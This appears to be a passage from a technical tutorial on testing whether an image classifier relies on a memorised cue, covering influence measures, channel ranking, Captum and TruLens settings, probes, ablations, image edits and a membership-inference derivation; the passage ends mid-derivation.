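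Averaging along a line from zero reduces the problem, because the line passes through points where the network's probabilities are not yet close to 0 or 1. If Powell's score stays at 0, Blair's probability rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.989 at the pink image. The pink channel contributes about 0.41 of this 0.489 increase, although its influence on the probability at the image itself is only 0.04.

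A difference between two probabilities flattens out in the same way. Leino and colleagues used this difference for the cars, since they define the comparison on the softmax outputs. It is acceptable for ranking units on one photograph, but the difference between the two scores before softmax is safer for comparing a memorised photograph with ordinary ones.

### Which images to average over

Averaging over as many images as possible is a mistake when the cue is rare, because of distribution linearity. In the invented network, the pink channel has an influence of 4 on the pink photograph and 0 on the ordinary ones, so if one of 100 photographs is pink, the channel's average influence is 0.04. The face channel's average is 1, so the pink channel ranks far below it and would overtake it only if more than a quarter of the photographs had the wall. If the researcher uses only photographs without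 the wall, such as a typical set of test images, the pink channel's influence is 0.

Averaging influence over a class shows what a network usually relies on, and it works well for common features. Leino and colleagues switched off the units in a fully connected layer of VGG16, starting with the most influential, and recorded how fast the output for the correct class fell. Ranking the units separately for each image or once for the whole class made very little difference on five randomly chosen classes. The choice made a clear difference for pixels, presumably because a sports car can appear anywhere in the picture, while the same unit responds to its roof wherever it appears. But a cue in one image out of 100 would hardly affect these results, even if its channel ranked first for that image.

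The distribution of interest for a suspected cue should be a single image, or a set of images that all contain the cue. Keeping the value for each image also helps, because an average can hide a channel's influence. If a channel has an influence of 4 on one photograph and −4 on another, the average is zero even though the channel mattered in both.

For a single image, the researcher still has to choose whether to measure influence at the image's own activations, along a line from a baseline, or over a cloud of slightly altered copies. The gradient at the image can miss a cue when the output has levelled off, and the line can include unrealistic points. Averaging over the cloud smooths out gradients that change abruptly between nearly identical images, but it won't help if the output is flat throughout the cloud. If two of these methods gave conflicting results on whether pink mattered at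 all, the researcher would have to find out why before going on.

### Early, middle and late layers

The choice of layer determines how precisely the measurement can locate a cue and how complicated a pattern a single channel can respond to. In VGG16, every convolutional filter is three by three, and the resolution halves after every two or three convolutional layers. The input image is 224 by 224 pixels, and a unit's receptive field is 5 pixels wide in the second convolutional layer, 60 in conv4_1, and 196 in the last convolutional layer.

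In the early layers, few receptive fields cover both the wall and the face, so the position of an influential unit is good evidence of which part of the picture matters. However, these units respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and the response to pink may be spread across several channels.

A receptive field in conv4_1 covers about 7% of the photograph, so it can fall entirely on a wall or on the roof of a car. The unit can respond to a combination such as pink without any edges. By the last convolutional layer, most receptive fields include part of the face as well as the wall. A unit there could respond to Blair's face in front of pink but to neither alone, and a picture of what drives it would highlight both. Units in a fully connected layer have no position. Leino and colleagues used such a layer to find the units that characterise a whole class, and they used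 conv4_1 for their pictures of car parts.

A middle layer is a reasonable place to start when the suspected cue is a background. Repeating the measurement one block earlier and one block later shows whether the result depends on the exact layer chosen. Trying ten layers and reporting only the one in which the wall stands out gives weak evidence.

A unit's measured influence also depends on whether the cut comes before or after ReLU. If the unit's sum is negative, its activation after ReLU is zero. Its influence before ReLU is then zero, because a small increase leaves the sum negative, but its influence after ReLU can be large, because the later layers would respond if the unit became active. With the cut after ReLU, a pink channel can therefore have high influence for a photograph with no pink in it.

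### From units to channels

For one photograph, conv4_1 has 512 channels of 28 by 28 units, and the formula gives each unit its own influence. To rank the channels, the 784 influences in each must be reduced to one number. Their sum is the rate at which the output changes when all the units in the channel increase together by the same amount. The mean gives the same ranking within a layer, since every channel has the same number of units. The maximum is the influence of the most influential unit.

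The sum and the maximum can rank channels differently when one channel responds to a large, uniform background. Suppose the two channels of the invented network were grids of this size. The pink channel's influence of 4 might come from 400 positions on the wall with 0.01 each, and the face channel's influence of 1 from five positions with 0.2 each. Pink would rank first by the sum (4 to 1), but the face would rank first by the maximum (0.2 to 0.01).

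The sum is the better choice for a wall, because its effect comes from many positions together. The sum can fail for a small cue such as a badge. If a badge affects two positions with an influence of 0.3 each, the sum is 0.6, which is less than the 0.78 for a channel with a negligible influence of 0.001 at every position. Positive and negative influences can also cancel, so it helps to compute the sum of absolute values as well. Leino and colleagues rank whole channels in one figure and single units in another, and do not explain how they combined the positions of a channel.

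The ranking should include channels with strongly negative influence. Leino and colleagues reduced VGG16 to the units with the most positive and most negative influence on one class. In all five classes they tested, the reduced network recognised more of the images than the full one, and for chainsaws the share rose from 14% to 71%. In a face classifier, a channel that responds to ordinary grey backgrounds and lowers Blair's score would appear at the bottom of the list, and it could partly explain why a pink wall raises his score.

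Influence alone can be useless in the last convolutional layer. Many networks average each channel there over all positions and compute the class scores as weighted sums of the averages. A unit's influence on Blair's score is then its channel's weight divided by the number of positions, which is the same at every position in every photograph. Comparing pink photographs with ordinary ones would show no difference in influence, even if the network recognised Blair only by the wall. The contribution of a channel that detects the wall would differ, because its activation is higher when the wall is there, so it is wise to rank the channels by contribution too.

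Some popular tools do not give the ranking that this test needs. *Grad-CAM*, a common method for drawing heatmaps, averages the gradients in each channel and multiplies them by the activations. It then adds up the channels and discards negative values, according to the *Algorithm Descriptions* of Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. The heatmap may well highlight the wall, but it does not show which channels responded to the wall, because they have been added together. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2026) presents an interactive program that compares channels by their activations. The program could help to find channels that respond to pink, but activations do not show whether Blair's score depends on those channels.

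### Back to the pixels

Once a channel ranks high, the researcher needs to know what it responds to. Leino and colleagues visualize this by applying their measure again, with the selected unit's activation as the quantity of interest and the pixels as the inputs. They scale red, green and blue separately, and everything outside the unit's receptive field appears dark.

This second measurement shows which pixels drive the unit, but not how strongly the unit affects Blair's score, which the ranking measures. A picture of a whole channel can therefore be misleading. For example, a channel for reddish colours might respond to both the lips and the wall, while only its units on the wall influence the score. The picture would highlight both. Drawing the most influential units one at a time, or weighting each position by its influence on the score, avoids this problem.

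Scaling the original pixels can hide dark cues, because a black pixel stays black at any scale. If the cue were a black curtain, the scaled picture might show nothing there, even if the unit depended on the curtain more than on anything else. A separate map of the pixel influences would show the curtain's influence.

Combining the colours can make a cue disappear too. For example, a filter like the one that responds to pink has a weight of +1 on red and −1 on green, so the influence of every pixel on it is zero when averaged over red, green and blue. If the software multiplies the influences by the pixel values before averaging, the result on a pink wall is not zero, but it reflects only the difference between the red and green values.

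Software often adds a threshold. According to *Visualization Methods*, a documentation page for TruLens, another explanation library, its tool for drawing single channels averages over the colours by default. It then dims every pixel at or below the 50th percentile to an opacity of 0.2. Because the threshold is relative to the picture, up to half of the pixels stay bright even if the channel barely responds to any of them. Comparing strength between two such pictures therefore requires the underlying values.

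Even a faithful picture shows only where the unit gets its input. If the wall is highlighted, the unit may be responding to pink, smooth surfaces, bright light, or the absence of other people. Leino and colleagues interpret the highlight on the car roof as the hard top because a hard top distinguishes a sports car from a convertible. This is plausible, but they did not vary the roof to check.

### Comparing with ordinary images

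The last step is to compute the same numbers for the ordinary photographs of Blair and compare them with those for the pink one. At least some of the ordinary photographs should come from the training set, because training on a photograph can change the gradients at that photograph. A difference between the pink training image and ordinary test images might therefore have nothing to do with the wall.

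With only one pink image, researchers can't estimate how much the influence varies among pink images, but they can use the ordinary images to estimate how much it varies without the wall. Suppose the pink channel's influence is higher on the pink photograph than on any of 99 ordinary ones. If the pink photograph were no different from the rest, the chance of this would be 1 in 100 for a channel chosen in advance. But conv4_1 has 512 channels, and the pink photograph would have the highest value on about five of them by chance. Picking one of these afterwards and calling it the pink channel would not be evidence that the classifier had learned the cue.

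One solution is to first find the channels that respond to pink walls in photographs without Blair, and only then look at their influence on his score. Another is to examine all the channels but require a much larger difference. Either way, the comparison can only show that the score is unusually sensitive to a channel when the wall is present. To find out whether the wall changes the answer, the researcher has to change the channel's activation or the image itself.

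### Software

Two libraries offer a function named InternalInfluence. Both cite the 2018 paper as their source, but the functions return different numbers with their usual settings.

Captum works with networks written in PyTorch, a common machine learning framework. The user supplies a network, a layer, some images and the number of the class to explain. The function then approximates an average of gradients along a path from a baseline to each image, as Captum's *Layer Attribution* describes. By default, the baseline is all zeros, the path has 50 steps, and the function measures the influence of the layer's output. It returns a value for every unit and every image, so the user has to combine values across positions.

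Captum's code interpolates between the baseline and the photograph in pixel space, and averages the gradients at the chosen layer without multiplying them by activations. Conductance follows the same path, but Leino and Fredrikson used a straight line within the layer in 2020. Without the multiplication, the results generally do not add up to the change in the output. Another Captum function, Layer Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line within the layer, starting from the activations that the baseline image produces, which need not be zero.

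The function measures influence on whatever number the network returns. The network in the documentation's example returns class probabilities, so a user who copies it will run into the problem with memorised images. But the function also accepts a modified network, and it is easy to write one that returns Blair's score minus Powell's. This version returns a single number per image, so the user doesn't need to specify a class number.

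TruLens' InternalInfluence function requires the user to choose the slice, the quantity and the distribution. For the quantity, a pair of class numbers selects the difference between the two classes' outputs, according to TruLens' *Attribution Methods*. If the network ends in softmax, this is a difference between probabilities unless the user moves the cut to the layer that computes the scores. TruLens' *Attribution Parameterization* explains how to do this.

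By default, TruLens also multiplies each influence by the activation, so the values it labels as influence are products of the two unless the user changes the setting. TruLens' *Distributions of Interest* describes this multiplication as a conversion from "influence space", the potential effect of a slight increase in each feature, to "attribution space", roughly each feature's net contribution.

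The functions would return the following values for the pink image in the invented network, with Blair's score as the quantity of interest. The first row assumes that a black image gives activations of zero and that activations grow in proportion to brightness.

| Function and settings | Face channel | Pink channel |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, default settings | 1 | 2.67 |
| TruLens, at the image, no multiplication | 1 | 4 |
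| TruLens, at the image, default multiplication | 0.5 | 6 |
| TruLens, line from zero within the layer, default multiplication | 0.5 | 4 |

Pink comes first in all four rows, but the ratio of pink to face ranges from less than 3 to 12. Only the values in the last row add up to the score of 4.5.

The number of steps matters less. The pink channel's gradient jumps from 0 to 4 a third of the way along the line. A simple sum that takes the gradient at the end of each equal step gives 2.72 with 50 steps and 2.8 with ten, instead of 2.67. Captum estimates the approximation error for conductance but not for internal influence. The easiest check is to double the number of steps and see whether the ranking changes.

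An all-zeros baseline is black only if the pixel values start at zero. If the software subtracts the average colour from every photograph before it enters the network, as many programs do, all zeros means a uniform picture in the average colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article on integrated gradients, notes that there is little research on how the choice of baseline affects the results. That choice can determine whether a suspected cue appears influential. With a black baseline, for example, a black curtain can account for little of the change in the score, because it is already present at the start of the path. A baseline that differs from the cue avoids this.

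Captum is easier to install today than TruLens. Captum's page in the Python package index, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists version 0.9.0, which needs Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. TruLens (2024) moved its tools for explaining neural networks to a separate package, *trulens-explain*. The package called *trulens* is now for tracing and evaluating applications built on language models, such as AI agents. *trulens-explain* supports TensorFlow and Keras as well as PyTorch, but its documentation names versions as old as PyTorch 1.2, and a user may have to set up an older environment to run it.

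Many settings affect the result, so a report on a suspected cue should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. It should identify the trained network and software version, and describe how the images were cropped, scaled and shifted before they entered the network. It should define the quantity of interest, including whether it comes before or after softmax and which class is the rival. For the slice, it should give the layer's name and whether the cut is before or after ReLU. For the distribution, it should list the images and give the baseline, the space in which the path runs, and the number of steps. It should also specify whether the values are influences or contributions, how the positions of a channel were combined, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values.

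The network should be in evaluation mode, as in Captum's own example. In training mode, some networks switch off random units at each pass or adjust their activations to the other images in the batch, so the same photograph can give a different influence each time. The report should include the values for every channel and every image, and the number of layers and settings the researcher tried, because it is easy to produce a picture of a bright pink wall when choosing among 512 channels, several layers and a dozen settings.

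## Telling a used feature from one that is only encoded

A network can encode a pink wall without using it, and a channel can also affect Blair's score without responding to the wall. Two extra channels in the invented network illustrate both cases. The third channel has an activation of 5 on the pink training image and 0 on the usual test image, but the later layers ignore it. The fourth responds to a yellow badge. Neither photograph shows a badge, so its activation is 0 on both, but each unit of activation would add 3 points to Blair's score:

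$$g(z)=z_1+4\max(0,\;z_2-0.5)+0\cdot z_3+3z_4 .$$

The two photographs still score 3 and 4.5. On the pink image the activations are $(0.5,\,1.5,\,5,\,0)$ and the influences are $(1,\,4,\,0,\,3)$, so the third channel has the highest activation but the lowest influence.

| | Output depends on the channel | Output does not depend on the channel |
|---|---|---|
| **Channel responds to the wall** | Pink channel: the network encodes the wall here and probably uses it | Third channel: the network encodes the wall here, with no sign of use |
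| **Channel does not respond to the wall** | Face and badge channels: the network uses them for something else | No evidence about the wall |

The result in the top left cell is reason enough to run an ablation, which can confirm that the network uses the channel. The top right cell is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient at an image can be zero even when the network uses the channel. This can happen where the output has levelled off, or where the score depends on the smaller of two activations. It makes sense to ablate the third channel too before calling it unused.

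The badge channel is inactive on every ordinary photograph, but its influence there is 3. Its contribution is 0, so a ranking by contribution would put it at the bottom. The influence shows that something could raise Blair's score through this channel, but identifying it requires images that activate the channel.

The pink channel is harder to find using ordinary photographs, because both its activation and its influence are low on them. A researcher who suspects that the channel has a threshold can raise its activation artificially. Setting the activation to 1.5 on the usual image raises the score from 3 to 7.

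The network could encode the wall in a combination of channels even when tests of single channels find nothing, as in the bottom right cell.

### Removing and keeping units in VGG16

Leino and colleagues tested influence by switching off the most influential of 4,096 units in VGG16 and by keeping only those units. Both experiments used classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs.

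In the first experiment, they also removed pixels in the order given by integrated gradients, which had outperformed similar methods in their tests. The network's output for the class it originally predicted fell faster when they removed units than when they removed pixels.

This comparison favours the units for reasons unrelated to the ranking. The curves plot the output against the percentage of features removed. One per cent of the layer is about 41 units, each of which can draw on the whole image. One per cent of the image is about 500 pixels, and the pixels around a missing one still hold much of the same information. Even a mediocre ranking of units might therefore have beaten a good ranking of pixels. Removing the same units in random order would have separated the effect of the ranking from the effect of removing units instead of pixels, but the published curves don't include this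 test.

The second experiment compared ranking units by influence with ranking the same units by average activation. Leino and colleagues treated each reduced network as a detector for one class and measured its *recall*, the share of the class's images that it recognised. They varied how many positive-influence and negative-influence units they kept, and reported the combination with the highest recall. Then they repeated the procedure with the activation ranking.

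| Class | Original network | Chosen by influence | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

The best sub-networks chosen by influence contained less than a quarter of the layer. But each sub-network figure is the best result from a sweep over many sizes. The sweep included the complete layer, so the best result could not be worse than the original network's, and some improvement could appear by luck. The paper mentions no second set of images for checking the chosen sizes. The recall of .71 for chainsaws may therefore overestimate recall on new photographs.

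This selection matters less for the comparison between influence and activation, because both benefited from a sweep. Influence did better in all five classes, by 8 to 50 percentage points.

Another difficulty is that precision, the share of images labelled "chainsaw" that really show one, was 1.0 for every network in the table, including the original. This would be remarkable if the test images came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but automatic if they all showed chainsaws. The paper doesn't describe the test images. If they did all show chainsaws, a sub-network could have gained recall simply by labelling more images "chainsaw".

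The experiments are reasonable evidence that influence is better than activation for identifying which units the classifier uses, but only for units that matter for a whole class. To test a suspected cue, the researcher has to repeat the removal on images that contain it.

### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the image, such as whether the wall is pink. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, explains that if a probe fails, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it. The review adds that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

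A probe cannot show that the network uses a feature, because it depends only on $h$, the part of the network that computes the activations. The researcher could replace $g$, the rest of the network, with any other function without changing the probe's accuracy. In the invented network, a probe could detect the wall perfectly from the third channel, which is 5 with the wall and 0 without it. The probe might give no weight to the pink channel, even though the wall affects the score only through that channel.

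Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. Then they trained probes to recognise the tense of other sentences, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after this restricted training and 82.9% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

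Much of this encoding came from the word representations the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random numbers and trained on the full data, accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Image classifiers often start from filters that another network learned on other photographs, so a channel that responds to pink may have existed before the classifier saw any pictures of Blair.

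The ability to recognise the cue can also come from the probe rather than the network. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, cites a theorem that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. Suppose a researcher has 285 photographs and averages each of the 512 channels in VGG16's conv4_1 layer over all positions. A two-layer ReLU probe with 1,082 weights could then fit any labelling of those photographs, even a random one. Schut argues from such results that a sufficiently powerful decoder could in principle read any concept from an untrained network.

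Simple probes, held-out photographs and a comparison with an untrained network strengthen the evidence that a feature is encoded, but they don't provide evidence that the network uses it. To get that evidence, the researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Elazar and colleagues did this for language models in 2021 with *amnesic probing*, which removes the information that a probe relies on. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of the property to the task. As a control, they removed an equal number of randomly chosen directions from the activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this control as a check on how much was removed rather than on what was removed.

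In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied how image networks encode the barely visible traces that cameras and software leave in pixels, such as those of JPEG compression, and separately measured how these traces affect classification. To measure encoding, they trained a linear probe to recognise how an image had been processed. To measure the effect, they classified each test image by finding the labelled images with the most similar activations. In one condition, only the labelled images of the correct class shared the test image's processing. In the other, only those of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much the processing interferes with classification by content.

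A probe can detect a feature that has little effect on a network's accuracy. For networks trained on computer-generated pictures, the probe identified how an image had been resized about 62% of the time, but the resizing changed classification accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. The paper calls these results comparable to those for networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Stojnić and colleagues also used a probe to test how well compression could be detected after each of the five blocks of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They trained one copy on ordinary ImageNet and another on a version in which compression strongly predicted the class. In both networks, the probe recognised compression well after two blocks. In the deeper blocks, its accuracy began to fall in the ordinary network but kept rising in the other. The researchers conclude that the ordinary network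 learned to ignore compression. Probing only an early layer would have suggested that both networks treated compression alike.

Falling accuracy in later layers suggests that a network discards a cue, but doesn't prove it. The measure of distraction is also limited because it uses a separate classifier based on similar activations, and a face classifier's own final layer may weight those activations quite differently.

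### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still encode the object in front of it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the expected background. They measured test accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background, and the lowest was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the lowest was 94%, close to the 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to tell the birds apart, but a misleading background often overrode what it had learned.

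This network started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may explain some of its ability to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and, for example, a coat or a dress in the bottom half. In the training data, both halves predicted the label perfectly. On test images where the two halves disagreed, the networks followed the digit, and accuracy in the worst group was 0%. Yet a linear classifier trained on the activations of the final convolutional layer distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy. With cars and trucks in the bottom half, which are harder to distinguish, the linear classifier worked well only if the digit sometimes didn't match the label during the network's training.

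They then retrained only the last layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. On the standard Waterbirds data, where about 5% of the training images have the unexpected background, accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The old and new networks compute identical activations up to the last layer, so any probe on those activations would give the same results for both. The networks differ only in how much their output uses the background. The equivalent in the invented network would be reducing the pink channel's coefficient from 4 to 0 without changing the channel itself.

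Retraining doesn't achieve this unless the new data break the link between the cue and the label. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance between common and rare groups in both stages of training, and found that retraining generally helped only when the second set of images was better balanced than the first. Even then, the cue may still have some effect. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retrained networks remained susceptible to spurious correlations in tests that included medical data.

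When a cue occurs in only one photograph, someone has to edit images to make a balanced set. If retraining lowers Blair's score on the pink photograph, the old last layer may have relied on the wall or on anything else that distinguishes the two sets of images, so retraining is a less specific test than ablation.

### Ablating the channel

An ablation replaces the channel's activation with a reference value before $g$ computes the output. With zero as the reference value, the invented network gives these scores for Blair:

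| Channel set to zero | Usual test image | Pink training image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.5 |
| Face | 0 | 4 |
| Pink | 3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 |
| Badge | 3 | 4.5 |

Removing the pink channel lowers the score for the pink image from 4.5 to 0.5. Removing the third channel doesn't change the score, even though that channel has an activation of 5. The network encodes the wall in both channels but uses only the pink one.

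Multiplying the gradient by the activation would have predicted a drop of 6 points instead of the actual 4. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, class the 2018 influence measure as an inherently local gradient method and warn that such methods can misjudge a component's importance in highly nonlinear networks. The contribution along the line from zero is 4, which matches the drop here, but the two can differ when channels interact.

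A large drop in the score doesn't always change the label. If Powell is the only rival and his score is 0 before and after the ablation, Blair's probability falls from 0.989 to about 0.62. The network used the wall to compute the score, but the face would have been enough to produce the label "Tony Blair".

The researcher should record the effect on the images and the class in question, because accuracy over all classes can hide it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that most units mattered mainly for a subset of classes, and that single units mattered only slightly more than random directions for overall accuracy.

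It also helps to ablate other channels for comparison, such as a random selection with similar activations on the same image. If removing any of them lowers Blair's score by about 4 points, the result for the pink channel isn't evidence that the classifier uses pink.

A channel's selectivity is no substitute for this test. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selectively a channel responds to one class. They compared its mean activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean for all the others, $\mu_{-\max}$:

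$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}} .$$

The selectivity index is 1 for a channel that is active for only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all classes. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ablating the more selective channels tended to have less effect (a rank correlation of −0.43). This result is about classes rather than cues, but the third channel is the same kind of case, since it would have a selectivity of 1 for pink walls.

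### What to put in the channel's place

Setting a channel to zero can give it an activation that the network never encounters. Suppose another channel measures brightness, its activation $z_5$ is between 4 and 6 in every photograph, and the score includes the term $-2\max(0,\,3-z_5)$. The term is zero for every photograph, so small differences in brightness don't affect the score. But setting the channel to zero lowers the score by 6 points, so a researcher comparing ablations would wrongly conclude that brightness matters more than the pink wall.

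Li and Janson distinguish two effects of replacing a component's value in an ablation. *Deletion* removes the information the component carried about the image. *Spoofing* adds false information through the replacement value, which can make the network respond as if to a different image or behave as it never did in training. An ablation is meant to measure only deletion.

One study compared several replacement values in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences it had to complete with the right person's name. One method was *optimal ablation*, which searches for the constant that changes the model's predictions least. For the median component, inserting this constant had 11% of the effect of zeroing and 33% of the effect of inserting the mean. Any constant removes all information about the particular input, so the rest of the effect of zeroing or inserting the mean was due to spoofing.

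Morcos and colleagues found that replacing an activation with its mean did more damage than replacing it with zero. This may be because ReLU sets many activations to exactly zero, so later layers often receive zeros but may rarely receive the same average value at every position. Zero is a natural value for a pink channel that is inactive in most photographs, but not for a channel that is always active.

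Replacing the pink channel with its mean can also mislead, so the reference images used to compute the mean should lack the cue. If the researcher averages only over photographs with pink walls, the mean is about 1.5, and the score stays at 4.5 as if the network didn't use the wall. If half of the photographs have the wall, the mean is 0.8 and the score falls only to 1.7. With ordinary photographs alone, the mean is 0.1 and the score falls to 0.5.

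Optimal ablation can fail for the same reason. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for locating the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, starts the search for the best constant at the component's mean over the task's examples and adjusts that value in up to 1,000 steps. If the pink photograph were the only example, the best constant would be the channel's own activation on it, so the ablation would have no effect.

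Another option is to copy the activation from a similar image. The researcher edits the photograph to make the wall grey, runs the edited version through the network, and inserts its pink-channel activations into the computation for the original. The positions stay aligned, so activations over Blair's face still come from Blair's face. Li and Janson call such a replacement *counterfactual* and consider it perhaps the best of the earlier methods when a suitable pair of inputs exists. However, someone has to construct the pair, and the new activations may still carry information about the original.

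The activation can also be copied from the original photograph into the edited one. If the edited photograph has activations of 0.5 for the face and 0.1 for pink, its score is 0.5. Inserting the original pink activation of 1.5 brings the score back to 4.5. The pink channel is then sufficient to restore the wall's effect, as well as necessary for it. If replacing the pink activation with zero, an ordinary mean or a copied activation lowers the score by similar amounts, the drop is unlikely to come from the choice of replacement value.

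### Channels that cover for each other

An ablation can have almost no effect even though the network uses the cue. Suppose two channels respond to pink, with activations of 1.5 and 1.4 on the training image, and the network uses the larger of the two:

$$g=z_1+4\max\bigl(0,\;\max(z_2,z_2')-0.5\bigr).$$

Setting the first channel to zero lowers the score only from 4.5 to 4.1, because the second takes over. Setting the second to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the score to 0.5. Influence computed at the image itself assigns all the credit to the first channel, so neither influence nor single ablations would reveal that the second can replace the first.

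Training with *dropout* can encourage such copies. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any one. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity could respond by storing the same information in several places. In their experiments on handwritten digits, networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on the true labels.

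A small effect from one channel is weak evidence that the network does not use the wall. The researcher can find all the channels that respond to the wall, ablate them together, and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. The groups should be small, since removing half a layer will damage almost any classification.

### Changing the photograph

Editing the image tests the whole network, so the researcher does not need to know where the network encodes the cue. If repainting the pink wall grey lowers Blair's score from 4.5 to 0.5, the score depended on something in the repainted area, even if the network has a dozen backup channels.

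The result also depends on what replaces the removed feature. In their pictures with a digit on top, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the digit with black. They note that the network may still use the empty area, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty square may look more like a 1. In a test with nine groups of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 92% for objects on black and 86% for objects on backgrounds taken at random from other images. Both replacements remove the usual cue, but a random background may also add a misleading one.

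The researcher should try replacing the pink wall with several other colours and with a few walls from real photographs. Repainting can also leave an unnatural edge around Blair's hair, so the researcher should make the same edits to ordinary photographs of him. A drop that appears there too may be due to the editing.

Pasting the cue into images of other classes tests whether it shifts the classifier's predictions towards Blair. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used this design with dogs, ships and cars. A small patch served as a shortcut for "dog", and the researchers added it to test images of ships. If a network has learned the shortcut, it should label more of these ships as dogs. Yang and colleagues' *spurious score* also measures how adding a pattern to an image changes a network's predictions.

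In the invented network, pasting the pink wall behind Powell gives the Blair class a score of 4, with the face channel at 0. If a network used the wall only in combination with Blair's face, adding the wall to Powell's photograph would have no effect. Removing the cue from Blair's photograph and adding it to someone else's are therefore separate tests.

Real photographs can replace edited ones if there are enough of them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, looks for examples that contain a cue for one class but belong to another. It then checks whether the classifier predicts the cued class more often for these examples than for examples without the cue. Suppose a face classifier is given photographs of people other than Tony Blair. It labels 6 of the 20 taken in front of pink walls "Tony Blair" (30%), and 10 of the 200 without such walls (5%). Chance would rarely produce this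 difference. But the photographs with pink walls may also share a photographer or a type of event, which could explain the difference. *UNMASK* itself uses this comparison only for screening, before it generates edited examples.

The strongest test combines the edit with the ablation. The researcher pastes the wall into a photograph and records how much Blair's score rises, then repeats the edit with the pink channel held at its pre-edit value. In the invented network, the score rises 4 points when the channel is free to respond and 0 when it is held fixed. If the score still rose 3 points with the channel fixed, most of the wall's effect would be reaching the output through other channels.

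## Telling an idiosyncratic feature from a generally useful one

Suppose the pink channel responds to the wall and has a large influence on Blair's score, and removing the channel lowers the score by 4 points. The classifier uses the wall, but the wall may still be a good cue. If Blair gave most of his news conferences in a pink briefing room, the wall would help identify him in new photographs too. A network trained on many such photographs could have the same weights, influences and ablation results as one that learned the cue from a single odd picture.

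Measurements on the network alone cannot distinguish an idiosyncratic feature from a generally useful one, because whether a feature is idiosyncratic depends on how the training sample differs from the population. Leino and Fredrikson developed a comparison with the population for *membership inference*, which means working out whether a given record was in a network's training data. A photograph is more likely to be a training image if the network classifies it using a feature that is more common in the training data than in the population. Their method needs the network's weights and other data from the same population, but none of the training data.

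### Sunglasses as evidence

In the sunglasses example, the rates were 30% in one person's training photographs and 10% in his photographs in general. Take a photograph of him in sunglasses that is equally likely, before anyone looks at it, to be a training image or a new one. The probability that it is a training image is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 0.1}=0.75 .$$

A photograph without sunglasses has a 44% chance of being a training image ($0.7/1.6$), so their absence is weak evidence in the other direction.

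The 75% assumes even starting odds. Sunglasses are three times as common in the training photographs, so their presence triples the odds that a photograph is a training image. If only one candidate photograph in ten is a training image, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability is 25%.

Such an excess is also much less likely in a large sample. If the person has ten training photographs, the chance that at least three of them show sunglasses is about 7%. With 100 photographs, the chance that at least 30 do is less than one in a million.

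### The weight of a feature

Most features inside a network take a range of values instead of being present or absent. Leino and Fredrikson therefore work out how much each feature should count when its values follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For photographs of one person, let feature $j$ have mean $\hat\mu_j$ in the training data and $\mu_j^*$ in the population, with the same variance $\sigma_j^2$ in both. Assume also that the features are independent of one another and that the starting odds are even. The logarithm of the odds that image $x$ is a training image is then a sum over the features:

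$$\log\frac{P(\text{training}\mid x)}{P(\text{new}\mid x)}=\sum_j\frac{(x_j-\mu_j^*)^2-(x_j-\hat\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

When the squares are multiplied out, the $x_j^2$ terms cancel, which leaves a linear function of the features:

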